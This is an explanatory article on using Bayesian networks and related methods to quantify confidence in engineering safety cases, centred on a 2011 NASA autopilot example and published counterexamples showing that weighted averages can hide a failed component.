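# Bayesian networks for measuring confidence in safety cases, and their use for frontier AI

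## Safety cases and the idea of measuring confidence in them

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Companies that build or run nuclear plants, railways, oil platforms and military equipment write safety cases to persuade a regulator or a customer to let the system operate. The argument usually concludes without qualification that the system is safe enough, but the evidence almost never proves this. Since the 1990s, some engineers have tried to calculate, as a probability, how much confidence to place in such an argument. One of their main tools is the Bayesian network, a graph of uncertain quantities whose arrows show which depend on which. Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli used one in 2011 on part of a safety case for an unmanned aircraft, and researchers have since tried this kind of calculation for frontier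 AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models.

### The argument and its reader

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) traces safety cases to Britain in the 1970s. A government committee had concluded that prescribing particular precautions did not make workplaces safe. Firms complied without thinking, and many rules were out of date by the time they took effect. The remedy was to make operators find the hazards, choose the precautions and justify them. Offshore oil, railways, defence and carmaking later adopted the approach, as did makers of some medical devices in the United States. "Assurance case" is the broader term, which also covers arguments of the same form about security or other properties.

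The developer or operator writes the safety case, and a regulator, customer or independent assessor judges it. Under the UK Ministry of Defence definition in ASEMS Online's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), the case should be "compelling, comprehensible and valid" for a given application in a given environment.

Many authors draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York devised in the early 1990s. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club, sets out the shapes. A rectangle holds a goal, which is GSN's word for a claim, and a circle holds a solution, which is a reference to evidence. Take an invented shutdown system for a reactor, with three boxes in a column:

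- The top rectangle holds the top claim: "The shutdown system is acceptably safe for use at this plant."
- An arrow leads down from it to a rectangle with a subclaim: "The shutdown system fails less than once in 10,000 demands." A demand is an occasion on which the plant needs the system to act.
- An arrow leads down from the subclaim to a circle: "Report of operational testing."

The subclaim is also a leaf, because it rests directly on evidence. A fuller diagram would have many leaves. It would also have parallelograms for strategies, which explain how a group of subclaims supports the claim above, and further boxes for context, such as the type of plant.

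When the author draws an arrow to the test report, they assert that the report is enough to establish the subclaim, but the reader may disagree. SCSC leaves it to readers to decide how well the evidence supports the top claim, and warns that putting an argument into GSN does not make it true. Somebody still has to accept or reject the system. Graydon's *Uncertainty and Confidence in Safety Logic* describes a process in which an analyst works upwards from the evidence, estimating the confidence in each claim in turn. The analyst, or a superior who has seen the findings, then weighs the final estimate against the consequences of being wrong.

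The licensing of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the early 1990s shows how unclear the level of confidence in a safety case can be. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, recount that the software in its main protection system was supposed to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. The industry's experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure strongly enough. A review of the whole plant then found that once in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a stronger claim could be made for a simpler hardware backup, and the regulators accepted the system on that basis. Extensive testing later supported the weaker figure. But Bishop and colleagues could not clearly establish how confident the assessor had been in either number, or how confident the regulator had needed to be.

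### A probability in the claim and confidence in the claim

Confidence is the degree of belief, usually given as a probability, that a claim in the safety case is true. It is different from a probability inside a claim, such as "less than once in 10,000 demands", which describes how often the system fails. One engineer might be 95 per cent sure of a subclaim while another, who distrusts the test rig, is 60 per cent sure of it.

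The two numbers reflect different kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance in the world, such as random part failures or the inputs a program happens to receive. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. More testing can reduce an engineer's epistemic uncertainty about a failure rate without changing the rate itself.

In the simplest cases, confidence can be calculated directly from test results. Bishop and colleagues calculate that if a system handles 4,602 test demands without a failure, an assessor can be 99 per cent confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands. This holds only if the tests resemble real use and the testers recognise every failure. An assessor who doubts either condition should be less confident, and how much less is largely a matter of judgement.

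Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, showed why a decision needs the claim and the confidence together. Suppose an expert will commit herself only to this: the probability of failure on a demand is below *y*, and she has a doubt *x* that it might not be. The worst case that fits her statement is a system that fails with probability *y* if she is right and on every single demand if she is wrong. For a randomly chosen demand, the probability of failure is then at most

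(1 − *x*)*y* + *x* = *x* + *y* − *xy*.

With a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands and a doubt of 5 per cent, the result is about 0.05, or one failure in 20 demands. Almost all of that comes from the doubt, so a more ambitious claim would hardly change it. To justify a requirement of one in 1,000 by claiming one in 10,000, the expert would need 99.91 per cent confidence in the claim. For a requirement of one in 100,000, she would need more than 99.999 per cent. Bloomfield and colleagues thought it unlikely that real experts would ever express such confidence, or that anyone would believe them if they did.

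The bound is pessimistic, since a system that misses its target seldom fails every time. Bloomfield and colleagues also tried a less pessimistic model, using the bands of failure probability that safety engineers call safety integrity levels. Level 2 runs from one in 1,000 to one in 100. They fixed the most likely failure probability at 0.003, well inside the band, and gradually widened the spread of belief around it. Because a failure probability cannot fall below zero but can rise far above 0.003, the wider spread raised the average. Once confidence that the system met level 2 fell below about 67 per cent, the average was in the band for the next level down. The two engineers at the shutdown system could therefore have the same best guess and still be right to reach different decisions.

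Some of the same researchers had helped propose a principle for British nuclear regulation, under which operators should make the risk as low as reasonably practicable and also be as confident in their claims as reasonably practicable. By 2011 regulators had not adopted a formal demonstration of confidence.

### How a Bayesian network works

The formula above takes the expert's doubt as given. A Bayesian network can be used to calculate that doubt from the evidence and from beliefs about how the evidence came about.

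Each node in the network represents something uncertain and has a set of possible values, such as safe or unsafe for a system, or pass or fail for a test. An arrow from node A to node B means that the probabilities for B depend on the value of A, and A is called a parent of B. (In an argument diagram, a parent is instead the claim that the subclaims support.) A node without parents has a table of prior probabilities, which are the beliefs held before the new evidence arrives. A node with parents has a conditional probability table, which lists a set of probabilities for every combination of the parents' values.

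The smallest useful network has two nodes, "system is safe" and "test result", with an arrow from the system to the test. Let the prior belief that the system is safe be 0.90. Let the test pass with probability 0.99 if the system is safe and 0.20 if it is not. (All of these numbers are invented.) Multiplying them out gives the probability of each combination:

| | Test passes | Test fails | Total |
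|---|---|---|---|
| System is safe | 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.891 | 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.009 | 0.900 |
| System is unsafe | 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.020 | 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.080 | 0.100 |
| Total | 0.911 | 0.089 | 1.000 |

When the test passes, only the "passes" column remains possible. The safe system accounts for 0.891 of that column's 0.911, so the updated belief that the system is safe is 0.891/0.911, or about 0.978. This step uses Bayes' theorem to reason from the result back to the system, against the direction of the arrow. A failed test would move the belief much further, down to 0.009/0.089, or about 0.10. The updated belief also depends on the prior. An assessor who started at 0.50 would reach only 0.83 after the same passing result.

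A missing arrow also encodes an assumption. If we add a second test with the same table and an arrow from the system, but no arrow between the tests, we assume that the tests are conditionally independent. This means that once the state of the system is known, the result of one test doesn't change the probability of the other's result. Two passes then raise the belief to about 0.995. But if both tests use the same faulty rig, so that the second always repeats the result of the first, the second pass adds no evidence and the belief should stay at 0.978. Anyone who leaves out the arrow by oversight will report more confidence than the evidence warrants, even if the arithmetic is correct.

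In larger networks, a computer program updates every probability by passing the effect of each new observation along the arrows. Filling in the tables is harder. SERENE Partners' *The SERENE Method Manual* (1999) describes a node with three possible values and two parents, each also with three possible values. The node's table needs 27 probabilities, and an expert has to supply them where there are no data. A formula can sometimes replace the table, if someone can justify the formula.

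### Why software assessors turned to networks

Hardware parts wear out in known ways, and engineers can often count their failures. They can then use a fault tree, which traces how component failures combine into an accident, to estimate from those counts how likely the whole system is to fail. Software does not wear out, and a program that has failed in certain circumstances will fail whenever exactly those circumstances recur. Developers remove the faults they know about, so the ones that remain are unknown. Much of the evidence a software assessor has is about the design process. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's record of research projects, fault trees do not fully support the evaluation of such evidence.

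Testing can fill only part of the gap. Bishop and colleagues cite a requirement that certain flight-critical aircraft systems have a failure probability of no more than one in a billion per hour. The same arithmetic that requires 4,602 failure-free demands to support a probability of one in 1,000 would require about 4.6 billion failure-free hours, or more than half a million years of operation. So assessors also consider indirect evidence, such as the skill of the team, the programming language, the reviews and the quality of the testing. They combine this evidence using what they call engineering judgement, which the physicist Richard Feynman took to mean "they are just going to make up numbers".

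Delic, Mazzanti and Strigini (1995), in *Formalising a Software Safety Case via Belief Networks*, quoted Feynman's remark and proposed using networks to make that judgement explicit, so that other experts could check it. One of their examples had a node for the probability of failure on demand, with six possible values from zero to one in 100, and arrows to the results of three test runs. They first treated the six values as equally likely. After 5,000 tests without a failure, the probability that the true value was one in 1,000 or higher fell from one in three to about 0.2 per cent. Zero, meaning that the software never fails, became the most probable value. Delic and colleagues distrusted this last result and suspected that it arose because they had chosen one in a million as the smallest value above zero.

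Others soon built bigger models. *Bayesian belief network model for the safety assessment of nuclear computer-based systems* (Fenton, Littlewood and colleagues, 1997) applied the method to nuclear computer systems, and Bev Littlewood and David Wright later used a network to study how testing and verification combine to support a single claim. The largest early effort was SERENE, a European Commission project that ran from 1996 to 1999. Its partners included the French electricity company EdF, whose experts built a network of more than a hundred nodes for part of a nuclear power plant's control system.

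In an example from the SERENE manual, the number of faults that testers find depends on two parent nodes, the correctness of the software and the accuracy of the testing. With accurate testing, the probability of finding many faults is 0.7 if correctness is low and 0.1 if it is high. With inaccurate testing, few, some or many faults are about equally likely however correct the software is, so an assessor learns almost nothing from a report of few faults. A reader who thinks 0.7 is wrong can dispute that number, which is hard to do with an expert's overall impression. The SERENE Partners admitted that many of the beliefs behind accepted good practice had no empirical confirmation, but they thought the beliefs worth writing down, partly so that somebody could test them.

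These networks modelled the system and the people who made it, including faults, suppliers and test teams, and did not start from a GSN diagram. In 2003, Guo proposed replacing such diagrams with a network. According to Graydon and Holloway, Guo's example made the quality of a safety requirement depend on omissions, misunderstandings and conflicts, but gave no probabilities for the nodes, so nobody could rerun it. Denney, Pai and Habli kept the written argument and built a network that roughly mirrored its structure.

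## The 2011 network for an unmanned aircraft and the counterexample to it

In *Towards Measurement of Confidence in Safety Cases*, Denney, Pai and Habli (2011) used a Bayesian network to calculate how much confidence the top claim in one branch of a safety case deserved. The safety case was for an experimental unmanned aircraft that NASA's Ames Research Center was developing. The published paper is four pages long. NASA also hosts an unfinished draft, which sets out the argument and the method but has notes to the authors in place of some passages. Some of its numbers differ from those in the published paper. Graydon and Holloway, who rebuilt the network in 2016, reproduce the published results beside their own.

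### The argument about angle of attack

The claim at the top of the branch is that the autopilot accurately calculates the aircraft's angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing loses lift. A hazard analysis had found that the aircraft needed a working autopilot to avoid hazards such as drifting out of its permitted flying area. The autopilot relies on a Pitot probe, a tube that faces the airflow and measures its pressure.

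For the claim to be true, the probe must send correct values, the specification for the calculation must be right, and the code must carry out the specification. The draft cites four pieces of evidence:

- Datasheets for the probe show a low probability that it fails when the autopilot needs a reading.
- Wind-tunnel experiments support the calibration constant that the specification uses for the probe.
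- The aircraft's designers reviewed the formula in the specification against flight control theory.
- A verification tool called AutoCert generated a proof that the code implements the specification.

To help a regulator judge whether this is enough, other engineers had proposed a second written argument, which would list the gaps in the first and explain why the remaining ones were acceptable. Denney and colleagues pointed out that there was little guidance on when a remaining gap is acceptable, so the regulator would be using one qualitative argument to judge another. They offered measurement as a more objective basis for the decision, but said it would "augment, rather than replace, qualitative arguments". A note left in the draft states more bluntly that the aim is to compute the confidence in the argument and use it to decide whether to accept the argument.

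### From five doubts to ten nodes

Denney and colleagues identified five sources of uncertainty:

- **U1, the sensor.** The probe may fail by chance. For simplicity, they assumed that converting its analogue signal to a digital one adds no error.
- **U2, the specification.** The calibration may be inaccurate, or the reviewers may have missed a mistake in the formula.
- **U3, the implementation.** The proof may be unsound. Software has to parse the code, infer logical annotations, generate the conditions that need proof and translate them for automatic theorem provers, and an error could enter at any stage. The authors left these stages for future work and relied on the judgement of the prover's developers.
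- **U4, the sufficiency of the argument.** The subclaims may all be true and still not establish the claim above them.
- **U5, the context.** The context that the argument cites for a claim or strategy may not be appropriate.

The sensor failures and the calibration error are aleatory. The other doubts are epistemic.

Each doubt becomes one node without parents (a "leaf node" in the paper), except U2, which becomes two. Four more nodes combine these six. "Accurate Calibration" and "Correct Formula" are the parents of "Specification Correct", which is itself a parent of "Computation Correct", along with "Proof Correct". "Argument Sufficient" and "Context Appropriate" are the parents of "Assurance Deficits Acceptable", where an assurance deficit is a gap in the argument or its evidence. The top node, "Claim Accepted", has three parents: "Computation Correct", "Assurance Deficits Acceptable"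 and "Low PFD of Pitot Probe", where PFD is the probability of failure on demand.

These arrows run from the evidence up to the claim, not from the system to its test results, so the program starts with beliefs about the evidence and uses them to calculate confidence in the claim. An analyst can enter later observations, but the published example has none, so its result does not use Bayes' theorem.

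### How the network calculates confidence

Every node has the same five states (Very Low, Low, Medium, High and Very High), each covering a fifth of the scale from 0 to 1, so Medium runs from 0.4 to 0.6. Because the nodes share a scale, an analyst can combine a statistical confidence level from a wind tunnel test with a reviewer's opinion. The result is a probability distribution over the five states. It gives the probability that confidence in the claim is High, for example, which is not quite the same as the probability that the claim is true.

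For each leaf node, the analyst chooses a mean, which is the prior confidence, and a variance, which reflects how sure the analyst is of that mean. The program builds a truncated normal distribution by taking a normal distribution (a bell curve) with these values, cutting off everything below 0 and above 1, and scaling up the rest so that its area is 1. Each of the node's five states covers a fifth of the scale, and its probability is the area under the curve over that fifth. In the draft, "Accurate Calibration" has a mean of 0.90, to match a 90 per cent confidence level in the wind-tunnel experiment, and a variance of 0.05.

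A node with parents also has a truncated normal distribution, but a formula supplies its mean and variance. If the parents have the values *X*₁ to *Xₙ* and the analyst gives them the weights *w*₁ to *wₙ*, then

mean = (*w*₁*X*₁ + … + *wₙXₙ*) / (*w*₁ + … + *wₙ*)

variance = 1 / (*w*₁ + … + *wₙ*).

"Computation Correct" has two parents with weights of 100 each. Its mean is the average of the two, and its variance is 1/200, or 0.005. The weights are meant to express how important each source of uncertainty is, but they also determine the variance. Weights of 1 and 1 would give the same average with a variance of 0.5, which is large enough to make the five states almost equally likely.

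The formula comes from Fenton, Neil and Caballero (2007), *Using Ranked Nodes to Model Qualitative Judgments in Bayesian Networks*. A ranked node has ordered states that map onto a numerical scale. Fenton and his colleagues wanted to spare experts the work of filling in probability tables. With five states for every node, the four combining nodes in the aircraft network would need a total of 1,000 entries. For one table in an earlier model of nuclear software, six experts met for a total of 12 hours and agreed on 81 entries, then interpolated the other 243.

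Tables made by hand can also be inconsistent. Engineers working with a telecoms company filled in a table for how effective testing would be, given the quality of the staff and of the test process. In their table, when staff quality was medium, raising process quality from low to high lowered the most likely effectiveness from high to medium. A weighted average with positive weights can't produce that mistake, and the whole aircraft network needs only nine weights.

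### Checking the published result

The published paper has a histogram for each node but omits the means, variances and weights behind them. Graydon and Holloway recovered approximate values by trial and error:

| Leaf node | Doubt | Mean | Variance | Share of the top claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low PFD of Pitot Probe | U1 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 1/4 |
| Accurate Calibration | U2 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1/8 |
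| Correct Formula | U2 | 0.85 | 0.01 | 1/8 |
| Proof Correct | U3 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 1/4 |
| Argument Sufficient | U4 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 1/8 |
| Context Appropriate | U5 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 1/8 |

All the weights in the reconstruction are 100, except that "Computation Correct" has a weight of 200 in the top claim. The values in the last column are the products of the relative weights along each path to the top.

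The reconstructed leaf nodes match the published histograms exactly, and the other nodes are within 0.9 percentage points. The draft gives both the calibration and the proof a mean of 0.90 and a variance of 0.05, which would put about 51 per cent of each in Very High. But the published figures are 57.3 per cent for the calibration and 81.1 per cent for the proof, so these priors must have changed before publication.

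The published result for the top claim is 12.7 per cent Medium, 64.1 per cent High and 23.0 per cent Very High. A rough check is possible by hand with the reconstructed means. Calibration and formula average 0.90, and so does the combination of that figure with the proof. Argument and context average 0.50. The mean for the top claim is then

(0.85 + 0.50 + 2 × 0.90) / 4 = 0.79.

The published distribution has a lower average, about 0.72 if each state is counted at its midpoint. Most of the difference comes from truncation. About 41 per cent of the bell curve for the calibration lies above 1, and cutting that part off lowers the average from 0.95 to 0.80. Truncation also lowers the probe's average, from 0.85 to 0.75. Replacing the original means with the averages of the published distributions gives (0.75 + 0.50 + 2 × 0.82) / 4 = 0.72.

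### A probe that fails too often

Graydon and Holloway then changed a single node. They supposed that the probe had been seen to fail more often than the argument allows, and set the mean of "Low PFD of Pitot Probe" to 0 with a variance of 0.0001. This amounts to near-certainty that the subclaim is false. The top claim changed as follows:

| Confidence in the top claim | Published | Rebuilt | Rebuilt, with the failing probe |
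|---|---|---|---|
| Very Low | – | – | – |
| Low | – | – | 5.3% |
| Medium | 12.7% | 12.5% | 59.8% |
| High | 64.1% | 64.0% | 34.5% |
| Very High | 23.0% | 23.3% | – |

The average falls only from about 0.72 to 0.56, but confidence in the claim should collapse, because an autopilot can't calculate the right angle from wrong readings. Graydon and Holloway could not reconcile "medium confidence" with a system that depends on a critical part known to fail too often.

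This happens because the network uses a weighted average. The probe has a quarter of the weight, so its failure can lower confidence in the top claim by at most a quarter of the scale, and the strong evidence about the software supplies the rest. An average makes sense when strength in one area can compensate for weakness in another, as with marks in different school subjects. But the argument for the autopilot needs both a working probe and correct software, so a better proof of the code can't compensate for a failed probe.

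Some of the other leaf nodes have even less influence. For example, if the reviewers discovered that the formula in the specification was wrong, the top claim would fall only to about 0.64 by the same arithmetic, which is still High.

Graydon and Holloway raised a related objection about context. If all the evidence came from an entirely different system, "Context Appropriate" should be near zero, but it has only an eighth of the weight, so confidence in the top claim would fall only from 0.72 to about 0.67. If the analyst also lost all confidence that the argument was sufficient, the result would still be about 0.62. The network could thus give High confidence to a claim whose evidence was irrelevant to it. This happens because the network averages in a doubt about relevance as one more item, when that doubt ought to reduce what every other piece of evidence contributes.

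### Whether the method can be defended or repaired

According to Graydon and Holloway, the published paper called its assessment a "preliminary investigation" and described integration into a quantitative framework for risk analysis as an eventual goal. The draft also says that the choice of weights and the assumptions of independence, among other things, still needed justification. The paper therefore did not present a finished tool, but these caveats do not affect the counterexample, which concerns the formula itself. Two of the three authors, Denney and Pai, later worked on other systems. With Asaadi, they developed a quantitative notion of assurance for systems that contain machine learning in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020).

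With ten nodes, anyone who read the written argument would probably still notice the failed probe. In a safety case with hundreds of claims, a reader is more likely to miss the failed part and has more need of a summary figure. Graydon and Holloway worried that analysts might use a reassuring total to justify not investigating a bad result.

The paper does not set a pass mark, and adding one would not solve the problem, because a regulator could not tell from the score alone what was wrong with an argument. A regulator who required an average of at least 0.6 would reject the aircraft with the failing probe, which scores 0.56, but an argument with mediocre evidence throughout could get the same score. The sensible response to the failing probe is to replace it before the aircraft flies, while mediocre evidence might call for more testing.

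Other weights would not help much either. Graydon and Holloway recognised that their reconstructed weights might be slightly off, but argued that the problem would remain under any weighted mean. The arithmetic supports this, because the weights must add up to 1. The failing probe would need about 84 per cent of the weight to push the top claim down to Very Low. Software known to be wrong would then leave the claim at about 0.67, or High.

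A different rule for combining the parents is more promising. Fenton and colleagues, whose paper supplied the average, offered four rules: a weighted mean, a weighted minimum, a weighted maximum and a mixture of the plain minimum and maximum. They introduced the weighted minimum for a case much like this one. Experts had told them that testing gives a poor result if it lacks either good staff or enough effort, although very good staff can compensate a little for low effort. Fenton and colleagues found that a weighted sum could not reproduce these judgements.

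To calculate the weighted minimum, the analyst takes each parent in turn, gives it its own weight while every other parent counts once, and works out the average. The lowest of these averages becomes the mean of the node:

min over *i* of (*wᵢXᵢ* + sum of the other *X*s) / (*wᵢ* + *n* − 1),

where *n* is the number of parents. If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary average. As the weights grow, it approaches the value of the weakest parent.

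If the three parents of "Claim Accepted" each have a weight of 10, and the failing probe counts as 0.1, the middle of the lowest state, the result is (10 × 0.1 + 0.50 + 0.82) / 12, or 0.19, which is Very Low. The original example, without the failure, would drop from 0.72 to 0.55, because the weak confidence in the argument and its context would now count for more. That seems fairer for an argument whose assessors rated its sufficiency at 0.50. The lower nodes would need the same rule, or the average inside "Computation Correct" would still hide a wrong formula.

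The minimum has a different weakness, which is that it does not reflect how small doubts accumulate. If an argument needs three independent subclaims and each has a probability of 0.9, the probability that all three are true is 0.73, but the minimum is 0.9. With thirty such subclaims, the probability falls to 0.04, and the minimum is still 0.9.

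## Whether the figures can be trusted, and what later methods changed

The failing probe was one of many counterexamples. Graydon and Holloway reviewed twelve techniques for calculating confidence in assurance arguments. Five used Bayesian networks, one used weighted averages, and six used Dempster–Shafer theory or related methods, which record uncertainty separately from belief and disbelief. For each technique, they tried to reproduce the published example and then find a variation that gave an implausible result. They found one for nine of the twelve. Two of the others had no example they could rerun, and the third's example did not lend itself to plausible variations.

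### How the techniques went wrong

Six of the techniques let good evidence on one point hide bad or missing evidence on another, as the 2011 network did. Three gave very different results depending on how engineers divided the hazards. A method by Anaheed Ayoub and colleagues, based on Dempster–Shafer theory, had both faults. Graydon and Holloway applied it to an invented system with 21 hazards and good evidence about all of them, and the safety argument scored 0.80 for sufficiency on a scale from 0 to 1. When they made the evidence for one hazard very poor, the score fell only to 0.77. They then relabelled 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, and the score dropped to 0.08.

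Other faults were specific to one technique. A pattern in the SERENE manual derives safety from two nodes, the frequency of failures and their severity. Graydon and Holloway invented two systems with the same four frequencies and the same four severities. The worst failure was among the rarest in the first system and the most common in the second, so the second system's expected harm was about a million times greater. Both systems got the same score because neither node records which severity goes with which frequency. A questionnaire by Sunil Nair and colleagues asks whether there is information on the competence of the people behind a hazard log. Two engineers with a long record of incompetence could get full marks, because that record is information on their competence.

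The method that Zhao, Zhang, Lu and Zeng published in 2012 builds a small Bayesian network for each step of an argument. Their example concludes that a system is safe because its engineers have eliminated hazards A and B. Confidence that the engineers eliminated both is 90 per cent, and confidence that they found all the hazards is 85 per cent. Graydon and Holloway changed only the second figure. Lowering it from 99.9 to 0.1 per cent reduced confidence in safety only from 90.0 to 86.4 per cent, so an assessor could be almost certain that the engineers had missed hazards and still be fairly confident that the system was safe.

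The cause is one entry in a probability table. In this network, an incomplete list of hazards matters only if the missing information was obtainable, and even then the premises count as adequate with a probability of 0.8. The published results also follow only if the probability that the information was obtainable is 20 per cent, but the printed input is 85 per cent. With 85 per cent, the pessimistic result would be 74.7 per cent, and it could not fall below 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 per cent, however bad the hazard analysis was. Zhao and colleagues described the table as "very arbitrary" and wanted experts to discuss it.

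Graydon and Holloway accepted that a technique could fail in such extreme cases and still be accurate in ordinary ones, but replied that only studies of typical analysts and typical arguments could show that it was. They had kept the original weights and rules wherever they could, so that the counterexamples would be hard to dismiss as misuse. They also pointed out that few of the papers explain how to turn the result into a decision, so a reader who sees 80 per cent can't tell whether that is ample confidence or far too little.

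### The evidence for accuracy

Most of the papers offered only a worked example with a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway found two empirical studies.

In the first, Lukasz Cyra and Janusz Górski divided 31 Master's students into three groups and asked them to judge steps of arguments on a five-point scale. When the same student judged the same step twice, the two answers typically differed by 0.62 to 1.03 points, depending on the type of step. The students' judgements differed from the technique's results by about as much, 0.66 to 1.10 points. This is encouraging, but Cyra and Górski had used the same data to set the technique's parameters, and the papers do not mention any safeguard against overfitting. The study also measured agreement with students, who may have been wrong about the arguments.

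In the second study, Nair and colleagues gave 21 safety experts a presentation on their technique and asked whether it would lead to more accurate assessments. Thirteen agreed, four of them strongly, and eight neither agreed nor disagreed. The experts had no data on the technique's accuracy, and people who have just watched a presentation may give the answer they think the presenters want.

Graydon and Holloway proposed three tests that would be more informative:

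- Different people who apply the technique to the same argument should get similar results. Passing this test is not enough, because a technique that always gave "medium" would pass it.
- Different but acceptable arguments for the same system should also get similar results, since no two engineers will write the same argument.
- Systems with higher calculated confidence should have fewer accidents. This would be hard to check, because accidents are rare and safety arguments are usually confidential.

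Simon Diemert, Caleb Shortt and Jens Weber interviewed 19 practitioners for a study published in 2025. They preferred qualitative methods and had concerns about quantitative ones. They mostly relied on peer review, checklists and looking for defeaters, which are specific doubts that, if upheld, would undermine a claim, its evidence or a step of reasoning. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) mention two of the objections to quantitative methods: that a nuanced assessment cannot be "reduced to a number", and that the methods may not give trustworthy results. The interviews help explain why few people use quantitative methods, but like Nair's survey, they record opinions about the methods' accuracy and do not measure it.

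### Other rules for combining claims

Some researchers responded by replacing the average. In 2012, Chris Hobbs and Martin Lloyd suggested two functions called noisy-or and noisy-and. Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025), in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, set out the formulas. Let *xᵢ* be the confidence in each subclaim or piece of evidence, and *vᵢ* the strength of its link to the claim above. Then

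noisy-or = 1 − (1 − *k*)(1 − *x*₁*v*₁) … (1 − *xₙvₙ*)

noisy-and = (1 − *k*)(1 − (1 − *x*₁)*v*₁) … (1 − (1 − *xₙ*)*vₙ*).

The "leakage", *k*, is the confidence an assessor would have without any of the evidence (for noisy-or), or the doubt that would remain if every subclaim were certain (for noisy-and).

Noisy-or suits evidence that can support a claim on its own. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, an assessor has 90 per cent confidence in an algorithm's test results, but the results give the claim only 17 per cent support because no finite set of tests can cover every state. A formal proof would fully support the claim, but no expert has checked it, so confidence in the proof is 50 per cent. Without leakage, the combined confidence is 1 − (0.847 × 0.5), or about 58 per cent. Complete confidence in the tests would barely change this figure, while 90 per cent confidence in the proof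 would raise it to about 92 per cent, which suggests checking the proof next.

Noisy-and suits subclaims that must all be true. With full link strength, a failed airspeed probe would reduce confidence in the autopilot to zero. But the result also depends on the number of subclaims. One broad subclaim at 95 per cent gives 95 per cent confidence in the claim it supports, but ten at 95 per cent give only about 60 per cent. An assessor who splits a hazard into parts must therefore raise the confidence in each part, or the method will fail the second of the three tests.

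Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina (2021), in *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases*, traced some of the implausible results to a different cause. A Bayesian network adds up the probability of the claim over every combination of true and false premises, so someone has to estimate how likely the claim is when a premise is false. In Zhao's example, that estimate was the 0.8. Nešić and colleagues leave those combinations out and calculate a lower limit:

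P(claim) ≥ P(claim, given that all premises are true) × P(all premises are true).

If the complete list of hazards counts as a premise in Zhao's example, the pessimistic result falls from 86.4 per cent to about 0.09 per cent. Nešić and colleagues also tried their method on the cases that NASA's researchers had modified, and the results changed as they expected. This shows that the method avoids known faults, but its accuracy on other arguments is still an open question.

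They defend the omission by arguing that if a conclusion can be true without one of its premises, the argument did not need that premise. That is too strict, because a second series of tests can add to confidence in a claim even if the claim would hold without it. A low result may mean that the argument is weak, or only that the limit is far below the confidence the evidence deserves.

*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) keeps the estimate but requires the analyst to justify it. It uses subjective logic, in which an opinion consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1, and a starting probability. For example, eight favourable observations and no unfavourable ones give a belief of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.2 under the usual settings. For each link in the argument, the analyst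 states how strongly to believe the claim if its support holds and how strongly if the support fails. Separate rules cover independent evidence, which reduces uncertainty as it accumulates, and overlapping evidence.

The main advance is a single scheme that covers the whole argument, including its assumptions. Earlier uses of subjective logic had covered only part of the argument. Herd and colleagues illustrate the scheme with a simple example, which is the same kind of evidence for accuracy that NASA's researchers had found insufficient.

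### Evidence with a shared weakness

None of these rules alone can show that two pieces of evidence might fail for the same reason. Hobbs and colleagues became interested in this problem when engineers discovered, after issuing a safety case, that a piece of test equipment had been out of calibration. The error cast doubt on every test that had used the equipment, but a safety argument is usually a tree, which has no links between evidence on different branches.

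Hobbs and colleagues took an example safety case for a train control system, with 58 claims and 42 pieces of evidence, and recorded who had produced and approved the evidence, when, and with what equipment. A program flagged a 29-page report that a reviewer had approved within three hours, then found that she had approved almost all the verification reports. Doubting those approvals cut confidence in the top claim by 68 per cent. Hobbs and colleagues treat the confidence figures as starting points to vary, not as accurate values, and compare ratios between results. A company can use such a result to decide whose work to check, even if it would not use the figures to decide whether the train is safe.

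A Bayesian network can represent a shared weakness directly, as Littlewood and Wright's 2007 network for testing and verification did. Graydon and Holloway note that Littlewood and Wright did not propose it as a general method for assessing arguments. Bloomfield and Rushby adapted Littlewood and Wright's work to assess how strongly a passed test supports the claim that software is correct.

The answer depends on the test oracle, which is the means of judging whether a test passed. Developers derive both the software and the oracle from the same specification, so the network has arrows from the specification to each of them. The main inputs are as follows:

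- The specification is correct with a probability of 99 per cent.
- The software is correct with a probability of 99 per cent if the specification is correct, and 50 per cent if it is not.
- The specification is testable with a probability of 95 per cent if it is correct, and 20 per cent if it is not.
- The oracle is correct with a probability of 99 per cent if the specification is correct and testable, 70 per cent if it is correct but hard to test, and at most 2 per cent if it is incorrect.

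Bloomfield and Rushby then compared the results with and without a rule that testing may start only if the specification is testable:

| | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect software passes | 33.07% | 13.33% |
| Correct software passes | 98.53% | 99.45% |
| Software is correct, given a pass | 99.49% | 99.85% |
| Software is correct, given a failure | 59.21% | 36.33% |

Incorrect programs pass so often because a wrong specification tends to make the oracle wrong as well. If the oracle were wrong just as often, but independently of the software, only about 8 per cent of incorrect programs would pass. The rule helps mainly by screening out most wrong specifications. The effect on the third row looks small because confidence in the software was already 98.5 per cent before any test, but the remaining doubt falls by about two-thirds, from 0.51 to 0.15 per cent.

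The figures for incorrect software do not follow from the printed inputs. To get them, incorrect software would have to pass a faulty oracle about 86 per cent of the time, but the printed table gives 30 per cent. With 30 per cent, the share of incorrect programs that pass would fall from 13.7 to 7.6 per cent, so the rule would still help, but by less. Bloomfield and Rushby say that they "plucked from the air" all of the inputs and that the relationships matter more than the values.

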